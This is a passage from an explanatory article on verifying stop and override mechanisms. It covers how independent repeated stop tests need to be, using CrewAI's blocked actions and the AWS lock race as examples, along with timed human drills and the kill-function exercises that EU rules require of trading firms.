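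The stops also have to be independent. Repeating an identical script 300 times in a simulator that always behaves the same way amounts to one trial. In Deng and colleagues' tests, CrewAI blocked all 672 rejected actions. If those were independent trials, they would put its failure rate below 0.5%. But the runs reused 42 tasks, and if the repeats added no new information, the bound would be about 7%. The right bound is probably between the two.

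More repetitions don't help if the dangerous condition never arises. The AWS race required one Enactor to fail to acquire a lock several times in a row, so thousands of stops on a quiet test system would provide almost no evidence about it. The deliberate delays and the model checker are meant to reach such cases.

One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause. A team with a result like this can't discard the unexplained failure and quote the bound for a record with no failures. If the team repairs the fault, it starts counting runs again from zero.

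### Practising with people

Automated tests press the stop button instantly, but a person first has to notice the problem and find the button. During the AWS outage, hundreds of alarms went off for a single team. The engineers needed 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly at the cause, according to Kazuya's transcript. The plans also had long random identifiers instead of readable names, which slowed the tired engineers down further.

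Live drills measure this human delay. AWS regularly holds organisation-wide "game days" where teams practise responding to failures. Brooker and Desai report that Amazon ran 733 experiments with deliberately injected faults for its shopping site before its 2024 Prime Day sale, but they don't say how many involved a person stopping something.

A drill for overrides can be fairly simple. The organiser puts a harmless action, such as an e-mail to a test address, into the real queue and asks whoever is on duty at night to stop it. The organiser starts timing when they report the problem, so the result includes the time spent finding the right screen, password or colleague. They then check the test mailbox to see whether the e-mail was sent anyway.

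EU rules require trading firms to have a kill function, but a firm that has never used it does not know whether it works. The firm can start by practising with simulated orders, including one venue that responds slowly and another that rejects the cancellation. In the exercise, staff have to establish which orders are still open and what the firm owns before anyone restarts the algorithm.
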